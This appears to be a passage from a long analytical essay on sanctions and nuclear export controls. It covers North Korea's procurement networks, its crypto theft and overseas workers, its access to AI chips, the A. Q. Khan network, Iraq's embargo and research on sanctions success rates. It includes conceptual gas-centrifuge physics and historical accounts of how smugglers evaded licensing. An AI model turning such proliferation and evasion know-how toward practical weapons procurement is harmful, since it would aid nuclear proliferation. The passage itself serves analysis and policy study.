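John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued in the Belfer Center's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016) that sanctions had improved North Korea's procurement. "North Korea, Inc" is their name for the network of state trading companies, which buy lawful and forbidden goods through the same channels. They based much of the study on interviews with North Korean defectors who had worked in these companies.

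They argue that a new resolution makes it riskier for a Chinese broker to buy for North Korea, so he asks for a higher commission. The trading company pays because it has orders from the leadership and cannot easily do without the part. The higher fee then attracts larger and better-connected Chinese firms that previously would not have bothered with the work. Such a firm can order the goods from a foreign manufacturer's distributor in China, as it does for its other customers, and the manufacturer sees an ordinary domestic sale.

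In a hypothetical case, a part costs $100,000 and the broker's commission rises from 10 to 40 percent. The buyer's total cost goes up by about 27 percent, from $110,000 to $140,000, while the broker's income quadruples. A weapons programme can afford the increase, and the higher commission is large enough to attract new brokers. A modest rise in North Korea's costs could therefore greatly improve the quality of its brokers.

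The trading companies also moved closer to these brokers. Their managers lived in China, where they could make deals without sending an order from Pyongyang. MIT News, summarising a Wall Street Journal article on the study, says that North Korea had become resistant to sanctions "by building up its business operations inside China". The Asia Society's *The Sanctions Paradox* (2016) reports that Park, in a lecture that year, called the result a "sanctions paradox" because the nuclear and missile programmes had improved while the sanctions grew tighter.

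Former managers are good witnesses to how they bought things, whom they paid and why they preferred Chinese partners, and they can report that commissions rose after a new resolution. They would find it much harder to estimate how many purchases failed across the whole system, or how fast the weapons programme would have grown without sanctions. People who succeeded in the trade may also remember their successes better than the deals that fell through. Those who had defected in time for a study published in 2016 could say nothing about the export bans of 2017.

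The mechanism also depends on the risk staying moderate. If a large Chinese firm expects to lose its access to dollars, no commission on a machine part will tempt it. freekorea.us' *John S. Park of the Harvard Kennedy School thinks North Korea has* (2014) makes roughly this point in reply to an earlier version of Park's argument. It accepts that North Korea had become better at evasion but points out that the US Treasury had been effective against the money launderers of al-Qaeda, Iran and the Medellín drug cartel. On this view, sanctions would work if governments assigned enough investigators to them. Park himself says in Daily NK's *Financial Sanctions Spurring NK Sophistication* that targeted sanctions achieve some of their aims but also encourage trading companies to become more skilful.

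The two positions are compatible, because small increases in risk raise the brokers' fees and may attract better ones, while a large increase drives them away. Washington has seldom been willing to threaten big Chinese banks and companies on that scale, because the damage would spread far beyond North Korea.

### The veto of March 2024

The Panel could continue only if the Council renewed its mandate, which for years was a formality. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal and China abstained. The mandate expired on 30 April.

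Russia had asked for an expiry date on the sanctions, and its diplomats argued that the Panel no longer served a purpose. Russia also had a reason to want the investigators gone, since by then it was using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, in breach of resolutions it had voted for. The sanctions stayed in force because ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. They have not changed since 2017, but the UN no longer has anyone whose job is to investigate violations.

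Eleven governments founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to take over the work of the UN monitors. They are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. The team has published three reports, on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia (May 2025), on cyber theft and IT workers (October 2025) and on workers abroad (September 2026).

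The team lacks the Panel's standing. The Panel had Russian and Chinese members, which slowed its work but made its findings awkward for Moscow and Beijing to dismiss. The new team consists of the United States and ten of its allies. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, notes in its *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* that some Council members appear to give the team less authority than a body with a UN mandate. It suggests that the team could admit more countries and explain more about how it works.

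The team's third report draws on information from the participating governments and on public sources, some of which the team could not verify independently. Before publishing, the team notified 35 countries so that they could reply. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the second report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations. North Korea rejects all of the team's work. In September 2026 its foreign ministry called the team a "plot-breeding organization", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026).

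The first report would have been the hardest for the old Panel to publish, because it accused Russia, a permanent member of the Council. It found that North Korea had sent Russia weapons and troops and received fuel and weapons in return, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. This trade needs few of the methods that the Panel had spent 15 years describing, because neither side has to deceive customs officers when a neighbouring great power supplies the goods itself.

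### Stolen money and workers abroad

North Korea now steals much of its foreign currency. Its hackers took $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to the second report, as summarised in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. In January 2026 the US State Department reported another $400 million for the last three months of 2025, which brought the year's total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

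One theft, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, accounts for $1.4 billion of that. Annual totals therefore depend heavily on whether the hackers manage one very large theft, and one year's total may be a poor guide to the next. Binance, the world's largest exchange, was reportedly the victim in 2026. Kim, in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, attributes that hack to North Korea, and his newspaper has reported an American attempt to seize $1.2 billion linked to it.

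Stealing cryptocurrency avoids most of the obstacles created by the UN resolutions. North Korea's hackers don't need a buyer for coal or a ship to carry it, and they don't need a bank until they want to spend the money. The controls hinder them when they convert the cryptocurrency into dollars or goods, because they again need brokers, many of whom are in China.

Workers abroad are North Korea's other large source of money. Resolution 2397 gave governments until the end of 2019 to send home North Koreans who were earning money in their countries. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 are still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. China has 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000. Russia admits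 many on student visas, and some build military drones. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages.

These figures are hard to reconcile. The average worker in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, and wages in China can be as little as a fifth of that. If all 35,600 workers in the low estimate earned the Russian average, they would bring in about $267 million, well short of $450 million. IT workers probably make up part of the difference. They take remote programming jobs under false identities and can earn up to $10,000 a month, so 2,000 of them at that rate would bring in $240 million a year. The number of workers is therefore a poor guide to how much money they bring in, and this includes the headline figure of "around 100,000", which is the top of a very wide range.

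### What the sanctions denied, delayed and failed to change

The sanctions did most to block bulk trade. South Korea's trade promotion agency put North Korea's exports at about $2.8 billion in 2016 and about $240 million in 2018, a fall of more than 90 percent. The figures come largely from trading partners' records, so they leave out coal transferred between ships at sea. But smugglers could not easily have replaced a legal trade in millions of tons of coal. Exports collapsed when China, which had been the main buyer of that coal, enforced a ban it had helped to write.

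There is also some evidence that sanctions have kept genuine weapons parts from North Korea. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines captured weapons, took apart North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine. It found that the makers had relied heavily on counterfeits of American and European components, according to *North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine* (Sokolin, 2026). This suggests that genuine components were hard to get, though a dishonest broker could also have sold the copies as originals. The missiles still flew with the counterfeit parts, though perhaps less reliably.

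By 2025, theft and overseas labour together were bringing in roughly $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion, about the same as North Korea's recorded exports before the bans. The comparison is rough, because hackers lose part of what they steal when they launder it, while coal costs money to mine. Still, within eight years the government had found about as much foreign income as it lost, with near-comprehensive sanctions still in place.

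How much sanctions delayed the programme is harder to judge, because nobody can say how long it would have taken with free access to foreign suppliers. North Korea took 11 years to get from its first, very weak test to the large explosion of 2017, and it started with help that included centrifuge technology from Pakistan. Higher commissions and fake components must have caused some delay and added to the programme's costs. The programme has not obviously slowed since 2017. In April 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, spoke of "very serious" advances and put the arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads. In June North Korea unveiled what South Korean officials believe is another uranium-enrichment plant.

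The sanctions have so far failed to change North Korea's policy. The UN resolutions demanded that it give up its nuclear weapons, and it now has more of them than ever. Peksen (2020), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Economic Sanction Effectiveness*, finds that sanctions have had no major effect on either the nuclear programme or the stability of the Kim family's rule. In late October 2026, 11 countries and the European Union promised to keep enforcing the sanctions. North Korea replied that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

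The sanctions came closest to producing a political result at the Hanoi summit of February 2019. North Korea offered to dismantle its main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the economic parts of the resolutions of 2016 and 2017. President Trump refused because the offer left other nuclear sites untouched. The economic measures were very likely hurting North Korea, since it asked for relief from them and did not ask in the same way for relief from the earlier, narrower ones.

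Ordinary North Koreans bore much of the harm from sanctions. Ryder, Ham and Park, in *Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK*, cite a warning that sanctions would "exacerbate the misery of ordinary North Koreans", and they find little if any improvement in human rights. 38 North's *Sanctions and Marketization in North Korea* (2018) argued that a shrinking economy would hurt medium-sized businesses and protect large companies with state connections. Those large companies procure for the weapons programme.

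### North Korea and AI chips

North Korean researchers have American AI hardware, but the known examples are old. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy examined papers that North Korean researchers published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. 羅 (2026), in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*, reports that the papers mention Nvidia's Tesla P100 (a server processor) and GeForce RTX 2070 (a graphics card for video games), and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 (a phone chip). All three went on sale between 2016 and 2018. The researchers used them for face recognition, speech synthesis and tracking objects in video.

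A P100 performs about 21 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore about 340, which is 2 percent of an H100's and far below the threshold of 4,800 in the American chip rules. The United States embargoes nearly all exports to North Korea, so sending even a gaming card there would be illegal, but millions of such cards are in circulation and nobody tracks them. The institute thinks the chips reached North Korea second-hand or through third countries. An earlier study by the institute pointed to a supply network centred on China, with shipping and finance in Southeast Asia.

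The institute found signs of laboratory servers and consumer cards but no proof of large AI infrastructure. Kim, who teaches international relations at Seoul National University, goes further, writing that North Korea lacks advanced AI chips and does not have the data or electricity to develop leading models. Hyuk Kim, who studied the country's AI research for 38 North in 2024, thought that sanctions might have hindered its efforts to get hardware, according to The Jerusalem Post. Published papers are weak evidence of what hardware North Korea has, because a military laboratory with smuggled H100s would have good reason not to mention them.

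North Korea could certainly afford AI chips. The cryptocurrency it stole in 2025 would have bought about 57,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade order. A thousand would have cost $35 million, less than 2 percent of the stolen total, and would have needed only a megawatt or two of electricity, which even North Korea could supply to a favoured site. If it has no cluster of that size, the most likely explanations are that brokers have better customers in China, that the leadership has other priorities, or that the controls have worked. There is not enough public evidence to tell which of these apply.

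North Korea may also not need to own the chips. Hyuk Kim warned that it could use shell companies to rent computing power from foreign cloud providers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers*. He accused no particular company. A North Korean front company might need only a dozen H100s, far below the threshold in the American rule of November 2026. Other American sanctions forbid dealings with North Korea at any scale, but a provider can apply them only if it knows who the customer is. North Korean IT workers who have gotten jobs at Western companies under false names could presumably open a cloud account.

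North Korea also gains AI knowledge through joint research. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) maps papers that North Koreans wrote with foreign academics, especially at Chinese universities near the border and in Harbin. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that North Korean IT workers abroad also use commercial AI services to write code and disguise their identities. For theft and fraud, these services are probably more useful to Pyongyang than a few smuggled servers, because they give access to the newest models without North Korea needing its own chips to run them.

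In November 2026 North Korea presented Fountain of Wisdom, a chatbot that refuses social and political questions (Morales, 2026, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*). State media describe it as home-grown. The chatbot is little evidence of what chips the country has, because developers anywhere can adapt a small published model and run it on a modest server. Most of the military uses that Kim describes, such as steering drones, tracking targets and analysing reconnaissance images, also run on older processors, so controls on the most advanced chips cannot prevent them.

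## What nuclear export controls stopped and what they only delayed

While it still belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea appears to have received centrifuge designs from Pakistan. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, members that renounce nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from other members, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

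The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made to process it, to states without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can track the material. It does not list that equipment or cover ordinary industrial goods that a weapons programme can also use. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government decides on export licences under its own law.

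The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps one list of goods made for nuclear use, such as centrifuge rotors. It added a second list in 1992, after inspectors found out how much Iraq had bought. That list covers dual-use goods, such as very strong steels and precision machine tools.

### What a gas centrifuge needs

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tube, or rotor. The slightly heavier uranium-238 molecules collect nearer the wall. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the basic separation between wall and centre as

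α₀ = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v² / 2RT]

where M₂ − M₁ is the difference between the two molecular weights, v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, a wall speed of 400 metres per second gives a separation of about 10 percent, and 500 metres per second gives about 16 percent. Making the gas circulate up and down the tube multiplies the effect, so a working machine achieves a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5 between its enriched and depleted streams.

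One centrifuge is never enough, so engineers connect many in a series of stages called a cascade. Making weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium requires raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,250-fold. At a separation factor of 1.5, each stage raises the ratio by about 22 percent, so 36 stages are enough.

1.22³⁶ ≈ 1,285

The older method, gaseous diffusion, needs thousands of stages.

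Because speed matters so much, the rotor is the hardest part to make. Its top speed depends on the square root of its material's strength-to-density ratio. Maraging steel is about three times as dense as aluminium but more than four times as strong, so a rotor made of it can spin roughly a quarter faster. The rotor also has to be almost perfectly balanced. Most of the other parts are stationary, and many resemble parts for pumps or oil equipment.

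A centrifuge plant is easy to hide because it uses about 160 watts per square metre, much like a restaurant, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000. A plant built to fuel one commercial reactor could also make enough weapons-grade uranium for dozens of bombs a year. The treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear energy therefore gives a state a lawful reason to own machines that could make uranium for bombs.

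### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, in 1972. According to *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he was visiting the consortium's plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 the plant asked him to translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch, which gave him unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

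Pakistan began trying to buy centrifuge parts before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about inverters, the devices that control centrifuge motors. Khan went home that December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The contacts may have been as useful as the blueprints, since a country that can't yet make a part needs to find a supplier for it.

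A. Q. Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978. By the mid-1980s, about ten years after the first purchases, Pakistan had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Pakistan had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building a bomb did not violate it. The suppliers' governments could have stopped the purchases, but many of the goods had ordinary uses.

Khan then reportedly began to order twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change because they believed he was working only for his own country. Pakistan was also replacing its first centrifuge model, the P1, which had an aluminium rotor, with the faster P2, which used maraging steel. Khan could sell the surplus components and the discarded P1s.

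### Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya

Iran became the Khan network's first major customer in 1987. Albright and Hinderstein write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that Iran later received 500 P1 centrifuges, which could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. The designs mattered more because Iran could use them to build thousands of its own centrifuges.

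Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organised much of the trade. His family's company sold computers, and he had met Khan while selling air conditioners to the Pakistani laboratory. Tahir told the Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 he had sent two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran on an Iranian merchant ship. He said the buyers paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases (*Press Release by Inspector General of Police*, 2004). Much of what the public knows about the network comes from Tahir, who had an obvious interest in playing down his own role.

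Khan also offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment in 1990. Iraqi officials suspected an American trap and asked for a sample, which they said never came. North Korea probably got centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and a list of suppliers, though at the time it denied having a centrifuge programme.

Libya placed the largest order. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Libya told inspectors Khan had first offered it centrifuges in January 1984, and that it had declined because the work was beyond its means. Tahir said Libya made its approach in 1997, the year it received 20 assembled P1 machines and parts for 200 more. It received two P2s as samples in September 2000, then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. At about 100 parts per machine, the order came to roughly a million parts.

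No workshop in the network could make everything Libya ordered, so the network turned to companies and other suppliers in 13 countries. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, a South African company built equipment to feed gas in and out, and machine tools came from Spain and Italy. Most of the goods went to Dubai, where the network repacked them for Libya.

### The workshop in Malaysia

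The best-documented workshop belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which employed about 30 people near Kuala Lumpur. Tahir brought it an order for aluminium parts and said they were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. He also supplied a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to run the machining. Staff recalled that Tinner took back each drawing once the part was finished and erased the copies on the company's computer. He told them he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him.

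SCOPE sent four shipments to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had sent anything to Libya, and they accepted that its managers had not known what the parts were for. Dawn reported at the time that one of the owners was the son of Malaysia's prime minister, which made the case awkward for the police. But Albright and Hinderstein also thought the owners seemed unaware.

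Published figures for this order disagree. Laufer puts the contract at $13 million, while the police say 13 million ringgit, which was then about $3.4 million. The police had the company's records, so their figure is probably right. Albright and Hinderstein credit SCOPE with 15 percent of the components for Libya, which would be about 150,000 parts, but Laufer says the contract was for 25,000. SCOPE made 14 of the roughly 100 different kinds of part in a centrifuge, so the 15 percent probably refers to kinds of part, not the total number.

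On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship, in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers. The police list includes about 25,400 parts, so nearly the whole SCOPE order may have been on board. There were 2,208 casings but only 400 clamp holders. The shipment had enough of some parts for more than 1,000 centrifuges, but too few of others and no rotors, so the "1,000 centrifuges" in press accounts were not complete machines.

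### Why licensing missed the parts

SCOPE's raw material was not on the list of goods that need an export licence. The company bought 300 tons of common grades of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm. The list covers aluminium only above a certain strength, because weaker grades are widely used in industry and are of little use for fast rotors, though they are good enough for casings. Even the finished parts were hard to identify. Malaysia's nuclear licensing board looked at photographs of them and said that they might belong to "many industrial or home components".

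Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had weak export laws, but membership didn't help much either. Turkey and South Africa were members, and their companies could receive goods from other members with hardly any check on the final use. Members told one another when they refused a licence but not when they granted one, so a buyer who spread orders over several countries could get many approvals without anyone seeing the pattern.

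Smugglers also used false end-user certificates. The paper trail ended in Dubai, whose free zone imposed few controls, and a European official who approved a shipment to a trading company there had no reliable way to learn where it went next. The servers in the AI chip cases take a similar route through transit countries, usually with a fictitious end user at the first stop.

The courts were slow and had little evidence. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction two years later because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors dropped the case because they could not serve him in Pakistan or recover the documents. After 2003 Malaysia detained Tahir for four years and released him without trial. A Swiss court did not convict Urs Tinner, his brother and his father until 2012, under a plea agreement that sent none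 of them back to prison. In Pakistan, Khan confessed on television in February 2004, said he had acted alone and received a pardon.

Governments had also chosen to tolerate Khan, which better export control lists would not have changed. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could watch him. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment plant in April 1979, but Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December and the United States needed Pakistan's help against them. No serious sanctions followed in the 1980s. Albright and Hinderstein blame Pakistan's governments above all, for almost two decades of denial and obstruction, but they also think American officials too often had other priorities.

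### What exposed the network

Spies and defeated or frightened customers revealed more than customs officers did. American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, so officials knew which ship to search. Separately, IAEA inspectors in Iran found traces of highly enriched uranium in 2003, which suggested that equipment there had come second-hand from abroad. The inspectors followed the trail towards Pakistan. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its programme, and then handed over equipment, shipping papers and weapon drawings.

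Even with inside information, the people who searched the BBC China missed Turkish-made parts, which went on to Libya. Another container arrived in March 2004, and Libya reported it to the Americans and the IAEA.

Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was beginning and seven months before the ship was seized. Officials often present the seizure as the reason Libya gave in, but nobody can separate the causes with much confidence. Years of sanctions had given Muammar Gaddafi a reason to want a deal, the war may have given him another, and the seizure made it harder to keep part of the programme secret while he negotiated.

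The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls and to make private trafficking in nuclear weapons a crime. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that all its members should adopt catch-all rules, which let officials stop an unlisted item if they suspect it is meant for a weapons program. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010 and now uses it to require permits for AI chips.

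### Could they have built centrifuges themselves?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the three who described the centrifuge above, thinks controls of this kind are outdated. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he argues that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. The necessary machine tools and materials were once advanced but are now ordinary, and making a bomb still requires no better centrifuge than it did then. A plant using these centrifuges is also hard to find, so a state could build one at home in secret, and export officials would have nothing to intercept.

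His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 of them succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources" that many developing countries could now match. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. If he is right, supply controls can at best delay states that want the bomb, and governments should work on the reasons they want it, such as fear of a neighbour or a wish for status.

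This is a strong argument about what is technically possible. The countries that actually caused alarm, however, did not take the home-made route.

| Programme | Foreign help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Urenco designs and European parts from 1975 | First enrichment in 1978, enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s |
| Iraq | American design, then German engineers from about 1988 | A modified Urenco design on test in January 1991, no plant |
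| Libya | A foreign expert from the early 1980s, later Khan's network | No enriched uranium by 2003 |
| Iran | Khan's network from 1987 | First complete 164-machine cascade on test in April 2006 |

Iraq began with a decades-old published American design and soon had trouble making parts and running test machines. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, a small German firm, H+H, became one of Iraq's most important contacts. Dietrich Hinze, a co-owner, said the help had been more piecemeal than an Iraqi official claimed. With help from German engineers, Iraq was testing a better machine within about three years.

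Libya is the clearest case of a country that could buy centrifuge equipment but couldn't build a working program with it. "The Libyans didn't seem very competent at this," the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told the Los Angeles Times (2008). Libya's foreign expert left in 1992 after about a decade without producing a working centrifuge. Libya bought machines from Khan in 1997 but didn't run one successfully until October 2000, and none of its three small cascades was complete when it moved the equipment in 2002. It never received any rotating parts from its large P2 order. The South African company had tried to make the steel rotors and failed.

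Kemp accepts part of this. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions, and he concedes that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. This matters more than he suggests, because a government that is bad at running research will want to buy finished parts, which controls can stop. Such a government is also likely to be the kind of isolated dictatorship that other countries most want to keep from having a bomb.

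American officials expected something similar in 1960. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study which estimated that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and an advanced country's help to build a centrifuge plant. The study also expected that such a country would struggle to keep the plant secret. Kemp would answer that few countries are still so poorly equipped. But Iran had far more industry than Cuba had in 1960, as well as purchased designs, and it still took 19 years to test its first full cascade.

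Those 19 years are a poor measure of what export controls achieved, because Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988 and suspended enrichment for more than two years after 2003 for diplomatic reasons. Albright and Hinderstein judged it unlikely that Iran could have enriched uranium with centrifuges at all without Khan's network, but Kemp's history implies that it could have. Both may be partly right, since a capable state can succeed without foreign help and still save years by getting it.

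The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and Hinderstein worked, drew a gloomier lesson from the same events. It said that Iran and Libya had "nearly acquired" large enrichment plants before the world found out, so controls may not slow a programme long enough for inspectors to do their work. This overstates Libya's progress. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya would have needed another four or five years to assemble the plant, even if someone had delivered the rotors.

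### Iraq after 1991

The best case for supply controls is Iraq between the 1991 and 2003 wars. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and kept a trade embargo in place until it did. Inspectors found and dismantled a far larger nuclear programme than anyone had suspected. From the end of 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil for food and medicine, but the money went into a UN-controlled account, and a committee reviewed Iraq's purchases.

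The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for nearly four years. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, claiming that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programmes. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. The group found no concerted effort to restart the programme and concluded that Iraq's ability to do so had steadily decayed.

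American officials said that the strong aluminium tubes in Iraq's most notorious purchase, some of them seized in Jordan in 2001, were for centrifuge rotors. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq most probably wanted them for ordinary artillery rockets. The tubes were controlled goods and Iraq was breaking the embargo by ordering them, so the controls had worked, but intelligence analysts misjudged what the tubes were for.

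The American sanctions scholars George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Containing Iraq: Sanctions Worked* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2004) that sanctions had pushed Iraq into accepting inspections, cut off most of the money it would have spent on its armed forces, and kept out materials it needed for banned weapons. Critics had called the sanctions a failure because Saddam stayed in power and kept obstructing inspectors. Lopez and Cortright thought these critics were judging a programme of containment by whether it had changed the regime.

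Sanctions were only one of the things that held Iraq back. American bombing wrecked many facilities in 1991, and inspectors destroyed much of what survived. The four years without inspectors are the strongest evidence for sanctions, because they were then the main obstacle left and Iraq still did not rebuild. But fear of another attack may also have restrained Saddam.

By then Iraq was getting around the embargo. The Survey Group estimated that it had earned about $11 billion outside the UN's control, through smuggled oil, kickbacks and trade deals with its neighbours. The group also concluded that Saddam meant to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The policy had therefore delayed the programme only for as long as governments maintained it, and several governments were tiring of doing so.

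The embargo caused Iraqis severe hardship, which did much to weaken support for it abroad. But one widely quoted figure, half a million extra deaths among children, came from a 1999 survey that later researchers found the Iraqi government had manipulated.

### Success rates and the states that never try

Iraq also shows how much a success rate depends on what one counts. The standard tally is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, first published in the 1980s. It scores each case from one to four for how far the target met the demand, and from one to four for how much sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to nine or more. About a third of cases met that test in both the 1990 edition, which covered 115 cases, and a later one, which covered 204. Sanctions with modest demands succeeded about half the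 time.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the American political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted only five, about 4 percent of the 115 cases. He argued that force or the threat of it, not sanctions, had settled 18 of the others, and that in eight the target never gave in. He set aside six as trade disputes and found three impossible to decide.

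Pape's definition is strict. When a government gives way under both sanctions and an army, he credits only the army, though the two together may have caused it. His check is still valuable because it shows that most of the supposed successes depend on a judgement about causes. Neither count measures delay, and neither do Early's figures on sanctions busting.

Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, found a different fault. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that the threat of sanctions works mainly on states that never start a nuclear weapons programme. Since the late 1970s, American law has required sanctions against countries that pursue the bomb. A leader whose country depends on American trade or protection can foresee the harm and decides not to pursue one. Leaders who go ahead mostly have little to lose, so sanctions against them fail.

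A made-up example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose 20 states would start a weapons programme if nobody threatened sanctions, and 12 of them depend on the United States. The threat deters 10 of those 12. The other 2 and the 8 non-dependent states start programmes anyway, and the United States imposes sanctions on all 10 that do. One of the 2 dependent states then gives up its programme.

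| | Modest threat | Stronger threat |
|---|---|---|
| Deterred from starting | 10 | 12 |
| Started and faced sanctions | 10 | 8 |
| Gave up under sanctions | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate among imposed sanctions | 10% | 0% |
| Share of all 20 that sanctions stopped | 55% | 60% |

In the second column, the threat is more convincing and also deters the last two dependent states. Sanctions now stop more programmes, but their visible success rate drops to zero because the only states left to punish are those that don't care about sanctions. Statisticians call this a selection effect. In a paper submitted in 2001, Nooruddin found it in sanctions generally, using a model that jointly estimates whether a government imposes sanctions and whether they succeed. The unmeasured factors that led to sanctions also made them less likely to work.

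The claim that sanctions prevented weapons programmes needs its own evidence, because otherwise it could excuse any failure. Miller compared countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the sanctions laws of the late 1970s. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which both had weapons programmes and stopped them under American pressure. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he argues that a credible threat can also stop an existing programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

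The main difficulty is separating the effect of the threat of sanctions from other causes. A state that relies on American trade often has American protection too, and so has less need of a bomb. The suppliers' group published its first guidelines in the same years as the sanctions laws, and more countries were joining the treaty. Each of these could have reduced the number of new programmes. Miller's evidence shows that the list of failures is a biased sample, but not how many programmes the threat alone prevented.

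The threat of sanctions lost credibility with Pakistan, which depended on American aid but whose leaders could see after 1979 that Washington needed them more. A sanctioned state must also believe that giving up its programme will bring relief. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and substantial after a bargain, if necessary with government export credits. A reviewer of his work for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes that American presidents are tempted to abandon commitments made by the other political party, citing Iran as the example.

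### Iran's purchases and the return of UN sanctions

The Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions that December, with further rounds until 2010. By then Iran could make its own P1-type centrifuges, but it still bought many materials and instruments abroad. The UN set up a panel of experts, like the one on North Korea, to follow this trade.

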